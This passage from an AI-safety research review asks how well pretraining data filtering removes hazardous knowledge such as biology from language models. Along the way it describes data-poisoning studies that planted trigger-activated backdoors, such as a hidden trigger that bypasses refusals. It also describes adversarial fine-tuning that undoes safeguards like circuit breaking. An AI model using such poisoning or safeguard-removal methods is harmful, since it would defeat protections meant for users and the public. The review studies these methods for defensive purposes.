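In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no artificial errors. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

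The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on a subject. A penalty of 95% means the filtered model needs about 20 times as much compute as an unfiltered one, and a penalty of 99% means it needs about 100 times as much.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
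| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that filtered models did better than unfiltered ones on general topics, because they were trained on more articles about those topics with the same compute.

The weak filter, despite its errors, already produced most of the intended loss of biology ability. The strict filter made the model only slightly worse at biology than the weak one did, but much worse at neighbouring subjects, so removing more text looks like an unpromising way to make up for a filter's mistakes. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might be good enough in this setting, but doubt that it would be for much larger models, which can learn from fewer examples. They saw the same pattern when they made military history and warfare the forget domain instead.

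Each model was then trained on biology again until it matched the unfiltered one. A model that had gone through unlearning needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 92 million each. SGTM is therefore about as hard to undo as strict filtering, but it keeps more knowledge of neighbouring science.

Missed documents remain a problem for some alternatives to plain filtering. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that filters medical text out of ordinary pretraining and also trains the model against predicting such text. The developer can use different documents for each purpose, such as a small set with reliable labels for the added training. But the model still learns in the usual way from any medical document that the filter misses. The experiments used models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and did not systematically vary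 the quality of the classifier.

### What the leftovers taught the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They tested them on two versions of WMDP-Bio that they had designed to make the answers harder to guess. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Filtering | Multiple choice | Each answer rated separately |
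|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword list, with classifier review in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Keyword list and classifier review throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance when they rated each answer separately. In the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of their margin over guessing. Their average score on general ability tests barely changed or rose slightly.

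Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may come from test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that such tricks explain a related result, in which an attack that altered the models' internal activity worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the other version. One of their failed experiments also supports this explanation. To make filtered models even more ignorant, they trained them on documents full of deliberately false biology, but the scores often went up. False statements should not teach a model the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

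O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with adversarial fine-tuning. They trained them on two passes through the proxy papers, which took 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two high-end processors. The test was demanding because the papers included some that the question writers had used. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly broke *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous subjects. No model withstood fine-tuning when the relevant passage was also in the prompt. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

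These results are the best evidence that a small dose of surviving text can be harmless. The models had already trained on whatever the filter missed, and they still scored about chance when they rated the answers separately, so the finding holds whatever the filter's true recall was. Fine-tuning on 150 million tokens of relevant papers, read twice, also did not readily undo the filtering, so 10 million tokens of leftover text should have much less effect. However, Shilov and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may learn less from text in later fine-tuning than from the same text during pretraining, so each surviving token might have more effect than each fine-tuning token.

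A bigger weakness is that the unfiltered model learned little about hazardous biology. It was trained on all the hazardous text in the corpus but scored only 43% and 36%, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. Other open models of similar or smaller size scored between 52% and 65% on the same multiple-choice version. If the model learned so little from all the hazardous text, it could hardly have learned a measurable amount from a fiftieth of it. A model that learned more from the full set might also learn more from the text that passes the filter.

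An ability that remains after filtering also does not prove that the filter missed hazardous material. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on pictures that a filter had passed as safe still produced unsafe pictures at a rate of 16.6%. A stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the training pictures, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed seem unlikely to explain most of the remaining rate. A generator may be able to make an unsafe picture by combining ordinary things, which requires less exact information than a laboratory technique does.

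The results from the Spanish stories and the *Deep Ignorance* models seem to conflict on whether a small amount of surviving text matters. About 7 million surviving tokens noticeably improved a model's Spanish, while something like 10 million, on the assumptions above, taught a far larger model no measurable biology. Perhaps this is because the Spanish tokens made up about 1.5% of the small model's training data, while the biology tokens would have made up only 0.002% of the larger model's. The two experiments also used different kinds of test. Forget loss falls as soon as a model learns a subject's most common words, whereas answering a question about an exact fact requires knowing that fact.

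## Whether a fixed number of documents is enough

What a model learns from hazardous documents could depend on their number or on their share of the corpus. Which one matters determines whether one filter can protect models trained on corpora of any size. The main evidence that the number matters comes from data-poisoning attacks, which rely on planted documents.

Researchers used to describe these attacks by the share of the training text that the attacker controls. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gave a hypothetical attacker 0.1% of the text and found that three of four planted behaviours survived the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. The simplest survived even at 0.001%. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share always meant the same number of planted tokens, and the experiment could not show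 whether the share or the number mattered. If the share matters, a growing corpus protects a model, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion tokens has to plant a billion, which is a lot for anyone.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination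 three times, producing 72 models.

Each planted document paired a rare trigger phrase with nonsense. A model that had learned the pairing would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured how much the output's perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned the behaviour, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes learned the behaviour at about the same stage of training, after training on similar numbers of planted documents.

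Corpus size and model size changed together in these runs. A larger corpus dilutes the planted text, but a larger model learns more from each example, so the two effects might cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text test dilution alone, because they hold model size constant. The fourfold difference in clean text between them had little effect. But this range is narrow, since some developers train on corpora dozens of times larger than the biggest one here.

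The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They mixed the planted examples with 1,000 to 100,000 others, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of planted examples. The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. In one version of that test, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, and the attack needed 50 to 90 planted examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

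They also resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted the same switch to German. The number of planted examples again predicted success when the planted share varied from 0.1% to 5%. The amount of ordinary text the model had already been trained on also made little difference. Each planted example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. The texts that a filter misses would be spread across many batches, which is the more effective arrangement.

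The planted behaviour could also fade with further training. When pretraining continued on clean text alone, the language switch weakened slowly, and the speed depended on how the examples had been planted. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated the planted behaviour. Examples that taught the opposite worked much faster, and about 100 of them cut the success of the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

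### The recall a filter would need

If Shilov and colleagues are right to apply this result to filtering, a developer must leave fewer than some fixed number of hazardous documents in the corpus, no matter how large the corpus is.

The survival formula gives the recall this would take. The calculation again assumes that 0.1% of the corpus is hazardous. It also assumes 1,000 tokens per document, so 250 documents hold 250,000 tokens. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the filter could miss only one hazardous token in 2,000, a recall of 99.95%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it could miss only one in 60,000, a recall of about 99.998%. Longer documents, like the 1,680-token ones that Souly and colleagues planted, would lower the required recall only slightly.

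At its measured recall of 98.21%, the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list would leave about 9,000 hazardous documents in the smaller corpus and nearly 270,000 in the larger one. A developer would also struggle to prove that a filter had reached the stricter target. To be 95% confident that the filter missed fewer than one document in 60,000, the developer would have to test it on about 180,000 hazardous documents without missing any. O'Brien and colleagues had 10,809 test documents, which covered a proxy subject.

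The recall a filter needs depends heavily on how much of the corpus is hazardous. If the true share is 0.001%, the smaller corpus contains only 5,000 hazardous documents, and a recall of 95% would reduce them to 250. The larger corpus would still need a recall of about 99.8% to reach the same number.

### Why a trigger is easy to learn

There are good reasons to doubt that 250 is the right number for hazardous knowledge. All 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted taught the same association, whereas a technical subject consists of many separate facts, and one document covers only a few of them. The trigger phrase was also so rare that the model hardly ever saw it followed by anything else in ordinary text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

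An experiment without a trigger gives some idea of how much the trigger matters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. They then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to new sentences favouring that company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Unlike a trigger phrase, the companies' names appear in plenty of ordinary text.

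They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and set the planted text by share. The number of planted tokens follows from the size of each corpus:

| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
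| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

In the first two rows, similar numbers of tokens had similar effects even though their shares differed tenfold. The last two rows fit this pattern less well, so dilution may have had some effect. Share alone predicts the results poorly, because at 0.001% the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The number can therefore matter for reasons other than a rare trigger.

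However, the model learned only one preference, from 40 exchanges repeated many times. Most of the shift also disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models on ordinary chat and safety examples.

### How many times a model must meet a fact

Researchers can measure how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact by inventing facts and inserting them into a corpus a known number of times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes such a test on models with 360 million parameters. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. In earlier work with more repetitive text, Allen-Zhu and Li also found nearly perfect memory at 1,000 exposures.

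Larger models need fewer copies of a text to remember it. In *Hubble*, Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the corpora, each up to 256 times. The 8-billion-parameter model remembered more than the smaller one from the same number of copies.

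On some tests, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on it. In the smaller corpus, 16 copies of a biography let the 8-billion-parameter model pick out a missing detail almost every time when the prompt included the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Similarly, an attacker who already knows most of a procedure might get more than a novice would from a model trained on imperfectly filtered data.

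Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted text less well than models of the same size trained on 100 billion, although both corpora contained the same copies of it. This counts against the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough. Dilution barely affected a planted trigger, but it did weaken memorization of ordinary facts and passages. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of sensitive text relative to the whole corpus determines how well a model memorizes it.

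Forgetting probably explains part of this. When Wei and colleagues inserted the text only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not remember it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than if they had spread the copies throughout training. In a larger corpus, the same number of copies are further apart, so a model has more time to forget each one before it is trained on the next.

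Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues traced this process more closely in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). They added small artificial tasks, such as putting arbitrary tokens in a fixed order, to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In a small model, adjustments for common text overwrote what the model had just learned from the rare examples. A larger model had already learned the common text well enough that those adjustments were weak, so it kept more of the rare task and could build on it. Models learned less when the same examples came in larger groups spaced further apart.

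Even the rarest task in the experiment appeared about once every ten batches, or roughly 5,000 times in a full training run. The experiment therefore can't show what a large model would learn from a few dozen examples, but it explains why larger models might need fewer examples than smaller ones.

The evidence from natural text is less consistent. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. But *LMEnt* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times in its training data and forgot others that appeared over a thousand times. Some of this variation may arise because appearances are hard to count, since a page can mention a person or substance without stating the fact in question.

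Wei and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies could still supply the personal details. With many repetitions, the larger model answered better from a name alone when it had read paraphrases. Several differently worded accounts of a fact that remain after filtering may therefore teach a model more than one account copied several times. However, models that read paraphrases of general-knowledge test questions could not answer those questions.

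A model can also retain traces of a fact that it cannot use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which a model learned facts one after another. In 54 cases, the model learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. The statement still typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained from training. This is another reason not to treat the forget loss on the Spanish stories as a measure of usable knowledge.

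### From exposures to a recall target

Setting the recall target requires a number of documents, but these experiments give a number of exposures per fact. As a simplified example, suppose a hazardous capability requires 500 facts and each surviving document states ten of them, with every fact equally common. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger would then mention each fact only five times.

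| Mentions needed per fact | Documents that supply them | Recall needed, 500 billion tokens | Recall needed, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 99.95% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 95% | 99.8% |

If a model needs hundreds of exposures to learn a fact, a filter with 98% recall could be good enough for the smaller corpus. If a large model needs only a few, the same filter would let far too many documents through. For the larger corpus, 98% recall would not be enough in any of these cases, assuming the number of exposures needed stays the same as the corpus grows.

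Real facts vary in how often they are mentioned. A few appear in newspapers and encyclopedias, while many others appear in only one or two specialist papers. Using the average number of mentions would therefore overestimate how well a model learns the rare facts, and a procedure can fail if a single rare fact is missing. This makes filtering more effective, particularly if the texts the filter misses tend to repeat widely known facts.

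The *Deep Ignorance* results also suggest that 250 documents is too strict a limit, at least for models that learn as little from unfiltered text as these did. On the assumptions above, about 10,000 hazardous documents remained after filtering, 40 times the 250 that can plant a trigger, yet the models still scored at about chance level when they rated each answer separately.

### When limited capacity makes share matter

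In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes learned almost nothing from hundreds or thousands of exposures. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share. Below a certain share, models recalled almost none of the facts. At a 20% share, training for much longer did not help, even after a 70-million-parameter model had been trained on text about each person about 3,000 times and a 410-million-parameter model about 200 times.

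Gu and colleagues attribute this to the limited amount of information a model can store. Training fills that space with whatever reduces prediction errors most. If a biography appears too rarely, storing it reduces errors less than storing patterns from web text does. Training for longer on the same mixture does not change this.

They also derived how the threshold depends on the size of the model. If *M* is the model's size and *f* is the lowest frequency at which it learns a fact, then

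*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(1 + α)

where α describes how quickly errors on web text fall as models grow. In their experiments the whole exponent was about 1.15. They found a similar pattern in three families of open models, using the popularity of Wikipedia articles as a rough guide to how often each fact occurs in training text.

The number of exposures required to learn a fact is this threshold frequency multiplied by the size of the corpus. If a developer makes both the model and the corpus ten times larger, the threshold frequency falls about fourteenfold, so the required number of exposures falls by about 30%. Over the range that Souly and colleagues tested, the required number would look nearly constant. But if the developer enlarges only the corpus, the threshold frequency stays the same, and the required number grows in proportion to the corpus.

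So the same rule can make the number of documents look decisive in one experiment and their share of the corpus look decisive in another, depending on whether the model grows with its corpus. It would also mean that a small model trained on 15 trillion tokens is at less risk from a given set of leaked documents than a large model trained on the same text.

The rule does not explain everything that Souly and colleagues found, because their fine-tuned models stayed the same size while the data grew a hundredfold. It also comes from small models that had to store facts about hundreds of thousands of invented people, whereas a large model might easily store a few hundred hazardous facts. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies and repeated the others more often, a model that had recalled almost nothing reached an accuracy of 37%. By the same logic, surviving text that repeats a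 few facts is more likely to teach them than the same amount of text spread over a whole field.

### Image models trained on unsafe pictures

The clearest evidence that the share of unsafe data matters, rather than the number of examples, comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on seven sets of images. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them written to elicit violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results.

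| Pictures in the training set | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe pictures | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Two of these sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. The set of 7.9 million pictures led to an unsafe rate of 20.6%, and the set of 1 million led to a rate of 26.2%. When 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, sets of 7.9 million and 1 million gave almost the same rate, though the larger set had eight times as many unsafe pictures. If the number of unsafe pictures had determined the rate, the first pair of sets should have given the same rate and the second pair different rates.

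The rule failed for the smallest set, which had only 100,000 pictures. There, an unsafe share of 1.2% gave a rate of 23.5%, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the data. The effect also levelled off, with an increase in the unsafe share from 5% to 9.6% adding less than one percentage point to the rate.

Every model trained for the same number of steps and saw about 25.6 million pictures in all, counting repeats. The model with 1 million pictures therefore went through its set about 26 times, and the model with 7.9 million about three times, so the same 96,000 unsafe pictures came up roughly eight times as often with the smaller set. The comparison rules out the number of *different* unsafe pictures as the cause, but not the total number of exposures.

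To separate the effect of share from that of total exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on a set in which 0.6% of the pictures were unsafe. This doubled its exposure to unsafe pictures without changing their share, and the unsafe rate barely rose, from 18.4% to 18.8%. This is good evidence that share matters more than total exposure, although the test covered only one doubling, late in training, when the rate had already settled.

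Filtering never brought the rate of unsafe output close to zero. The strictest filter, which kept a picture only if four classifiers all labeled it safe, lowered the rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. In the ordinary filtered set, at least two of the three other classifiers flagged just 1% of the pictures. A model trained on real photographs that had passed the ordinary filter had a higher rate, 23.1%. Replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6%. If the generator is combining harmless elements, as Friedrich and colleagues suspect, it would still produce some unsafe pictures even if a filter caught every one in the training data.

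### How number and share can both matter

The poisoning and image experiments tested different things. Souly and colleagues tested how a model responds to a phrase that occurs almost only in the planted documents. Those documents supply nearly all the model's evidence about what follows the phrase, whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. Adding clean text lowers their share of the corpus but adds no conflicting evidence.

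Many different images can fit the same prompt. A model asked to draw a fight was trained on thousands of pictures of fights, some bloody and most not, and training pushes it to reproduce that mixture. Adding safe pictures of fights changes the mixture, even if the number of unsafe ones stays the same. The model's output therefore depends on the share of unsafe examples among those relevant to the prompt. Their share of the whole corpus is a good substitute only when safe and unsafe examples fit the same prompts.

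Overall measures of quality seem to behave more like the image results. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models and tested them on clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share, though the exact relationship depended on model size and training length. Such a test averages over everything a model does, so the clean training text counteracts the corrupted text throughout.

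Exact technical facts fall in between. If only a few documents give the right temperature for some process, another trillion tokens about football and gardening will not contradict them. In that respect a rare fact resembles a trigger, and the number of documents should matter. But a model may forget the fact between mentions or never devote any capacity to it, and both become more likely as the corpus grows. The filter may also leave behind novels and news reports that give the wrong temperature, and the few accurate documents would then have to compete with them.

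The image study offers weak evidence that exact knowledge depends more on examples. Nudity and sexual content, which require a model to know what particular things look like, increased most consistently with the unsafe share. Hateful and self-harm images showed no clear relationship with it, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest that these depend more on how a scene is interpreted. If the same division holds for text, filtering should work better against technical knowledge than the high rate of unsafe output left in the image models implies, but the amount of hazardous text that the filter misses would also matter more.

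For language models, the evidence suggests that the number of documents needed grows more slowly than the corpus, at least when models grow too. It does not support 250 as a general limit, because that figure comes from one easily learned behaviour and no comparable experiment has measured how many documents a body of technical knowledge would need.

### An experiment with scattered technical facts

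Such an experiment could use the maintenance manual for a fictional machine. Researchers would invent perhaps 1,000 facts about the machine, many of which make sense only to someone who knows some of the others. They would write ordinary documents that mention the facts in passing, argue about them or explain them to beginners. A few facts should appear in hundreds of documents and most in only a handful, as in real technical literature.

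Researchers would insert the same documents into corpora of, say, 100 billion, 500 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens, and train models of one size on all three. They would then repeat the experiment with larger models. Model size must stay fixed at first because larger models can learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of dilution. Wei and colleagues have already trained models of 8 billion parameters on corpora of the two smaller sizes, so university researchers could do much of this work.

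The results could be plotted on two graphs, one showing recall of each fact against its number of mentions and the other against its share of the corpus. The curves for the three corpora will coincide on the first graph if recall depends on the number of mentions, and on the second if it depends on share. The existing evidence makes a result in between more likely, and that would show how quickly the required number of mentions rises as the corpus grows.

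Questions about single facts would not be enough to measure a capability, which depends on using many facts together. If a model had a 90% chance of knowing each of 20 necessary steps, independently of the others, it would know all 20 only about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% if the chance were 99% per step. The ability to complete a procedure could therefore appear fairly suddenly as more text survives filtering, after a long stretch in which the model seemed to know many facts but could do little with them. The experiment should include a repair job that requires a whole chain of the invented facts.

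Finally, the researchers would build a filter for the imaginary subject, run it over the documents and train another set of models only on what it missed. For comparison, they would train other models on an equally large random sample of the documents. If models learned much less from the missed documents than from the random ones, the recall targets above would be too strict. If they learned as much, the number of documents at which models began to complete the repair job could replace 250 in the calculation.

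## Whether harmless training text can restore what was removed

Even if a filter caught every hazardous document, a model might infer the missing knowledge from the remaining harmless text. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, but several experiments provide relevant evidence.

To show that a filtered model can rebuild removed knowledge, an experiment must ensure that nothing the model received stated that knowledge. If researchers give the model the missing text and it catches up quickly, it has only relearned the knowledge. This doesn't show whether the model could have recovered the knowledge without the text.

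### A city known only by its distances

Suppose that a corpus refers to a certain city only as "City 50337", and that separate documents each give its distance from one other city. According to one document, it is 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a circle that passes through France, Algeria and Nova Scotia. According to another, it is about 5,800 km from New York. Only two points fit both distances, one at Paris and the other in the Atlantic south-west of Cape Verde. Someone who knows that cities are on land could already identify Paris, and a third distance, about 9,700 km from Tokyo, identifies it without that knowledge.

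Identifying the city requires combining the distances from several documents. A person would lay the documents side by side and draw a circle for each distance. A model in training processes them at different times, and each one adjusts its weights only slightly. If the model can name the city afterwards, with none of the distances in the prompt, it has done out-of-context reasoning.

Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea of out-of-context reasoning in 2023, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, including that it speaks German, and the model answered in German when they prompted it as that chatbot. The training text stated that fact outright. In a later experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, described in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the model had to infer a fact that no document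 stated.

Researchers hid the names of five famous cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of each one's distance or direction from other cities. They added noise to the distances and used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not copy the location of a near neighbour. The model then named the right city 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about which food people commonly eat in the city. It gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries.

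The other four tasks used coins, arithmetic and logic:

- In one, the model trained on single coin flips and had to say how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips.
- In another, it trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as *x* + 14, and had to write down their definitions. It managed this for most of the simple functions and struggled with more complicated ones.
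- A harder version mixed the outputs of two functions without giving either a name. The model did better than chance at identifying the pair, but still did poorly.
- In the last, it had to work out the values of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, after training only on whether sums of them were odd or even. It gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues tried with both models. Performance was still unreliable, and they thought that 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that a real hazard would require. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

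GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt, without letting it reason in writing, than when they fine-tuned it on the documents. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the city during training, rather than by recalling and comparing the distances when asked.

These results show an easy kind of reconstruction. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place. A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous technique has no such knowledge to connect the clues to. The functions task comes a little closer to that case, because the model also learned functions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, though it had already learned how to add. The training data also made the task easier, because it contained thousands of statements about the same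 few unknowns and nothing else. In an ordinary corpus, the clues would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make the inference harder, but note that more varied text could also help.

### Joining two facts without written reasoning

A hazardous procedure would usually require a model to combine several facts. The standard test uses two. A model learns from one document that B is A's father and from another that C is B's teacher, and is then asked who taught A's father. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can name B first. Otherwise, it has to identify B and use that result within its internal calculation.

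*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only with lots of training data. This is a serious obstacle to reconstructing a specialised technique, since each relevant fact may appear only a few times.

One question in the city experiment had two steps, since the model had to identify the country before it could choose the food. But the second step used a fact that is widely available online. GPT-3.5 did much worse when it had to combine two functions that it had only just inferred. It beat the baseline by 6% when one function fed into the other and by 20% when it had to add or subtract them. Even then, it had some help from practising the same kind of question with other functions.

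In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested inference in the opposite direction, from evidence to explanation. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the names of invented chatbots and descriptions of how each behaves, but no sample conversations. The model could then identify at least one of the chatbots from its typical replies. To do this, it matched the replies to descriptions it had been trained on rather than rebuilding missing information.

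Their second finding matters more for filtering. When the researchers trained GPT-4o to behave like a particular chatbot, it took on the behaviour more fully if it had first been trained on a description of it. By analogy, harmless text *about* a dangerous subject might make adversarial fine-tuning more effective, even if the model could do nothing dangerous with that text alone. The researchers did not test this on a filtered model, and the result may not carry over, because a chatbot's manner is far simpler than a laboratory technique.

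### How much the remaining text can reveal

Information theory sets an upper limit on reconstruction. Let *F* be the removed fact, *D′* the filtered corpus and *θ* the weights of the trained model. The mutual information *I*(*F*; *θ*) is the number of bits by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the fact. If the weights depend on the fact only through the filtered corpus, then

*I*(*F*; *θ*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *D′*)

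In words, training cannot put more information about the fact into the weights than the corpus contains.

For example, suppose a machine works at only one of 1,024 equally likely dial settings, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. If nothing in the text left after filtering depends on the setting, the text contains no information about it, and a model of any size has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly. If the remaining text rules out all but four settings, it provides eight bits, and the best guess is right a quarter of the time. But someone who has the machine can try all four. A filter that leaves only a few possibilities may therefore give little protection against someone with the equipment to test them.

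The limit rules out recovering a measurement that nothing else in the corpus implies. It still allows a model to recover an answer that follows from principles in the corpus, because the corpus then already holds all the information needed.

The inequality also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information. A document that prints the product of two enormous primes contains, in this sense, complete information about both, but no known method could recover them on an ordinary computer in a human lifetime. The inequality can therefore rule out a model learning something, but it can't prove that the model will learn it.

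The limit also holds only if no information about the fact reaches the weights after pretraining. This condition is easy to break, because an unfiltered model can pass the information on by writing fine-tuning examples or grading answers. A developer who filters the pretraining corpus therefore cannot rely on the limit unless the later data is also free of that information.

### Derivable, contingent and practical knowledge

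The limit suggests sorting technical knowledge by how a person could come to have it.

*Derivable* knowledge follows from principles in the remaining text. A cook who knows how egg yolks behave can work out that hollandaise needs gentle heat.

*Contingent* knowledge is knowledge of facts that could have been different, so somebody had to look or measure to learn them. The name "hollandaise" and the amount of lemon a particular restaurant uses are both contingent, so nobody could work them out just by thinking about eggs.

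*Practical* knowledge is skill, such as noticing that a sauce is about to split and rescuing it. Books convey little of this, so there is little for a filter to remove or a model to rebuild.

Contingent knowledge may become derivable as models and scientific software improve. Cooks found the temperature at which egg yolk sets by experiment, but a good enough simulation could in principle calculate it from the chemistry of proteins. A contingent fact may also appear in harmless text. If a page about custard gives the temperature, a model can still learn it after every page about hollandaise is removed.

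Filtering should therefore work best when a hazardous procedure depends on facts that are recorded only in the removed literature and cannot be deduced from other knowledge. It should work worst when anyone with a good general education in the field could work out what was removed. Image generators trained only on pictures that had passed a filter still made unsafe ones, perhaps because unsafe pictures can almost be worked out from the pictures that remain.

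Several of the sample WMDP-Bio questions in O'Brien and colleagues' paper ask for the result of a particular experiment, which is hard to derive from general principles. If the rest of the test is similar, their filtered models' near-chance scores are better evidence of missing facts than of what the models could derive. A benchmark that scored recall and derivation questions separately would be more informative.

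### Sequence models trained without viruses

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, predicting missing or upcoming letters much as a language model predicts words. Developers of several such models have left viral sequences out of the training data, which makes these models the closest thing to a test of whether a model can rebuild knowledge of a real hazard.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. They fine-tuned it on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. It soon predicted species closely related to the ones it was fine-tuned on about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. It did much worse when the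 test viruses came from a different genus, or group of related species. Longer training helped somewhat in one case and made no significant difference in the other.

This is relearning, with some spillover to species closely related to those in the restored data. The spillover still matters for filtering, because a developer who removed one species but kept its close relatives would probably have removed very little.

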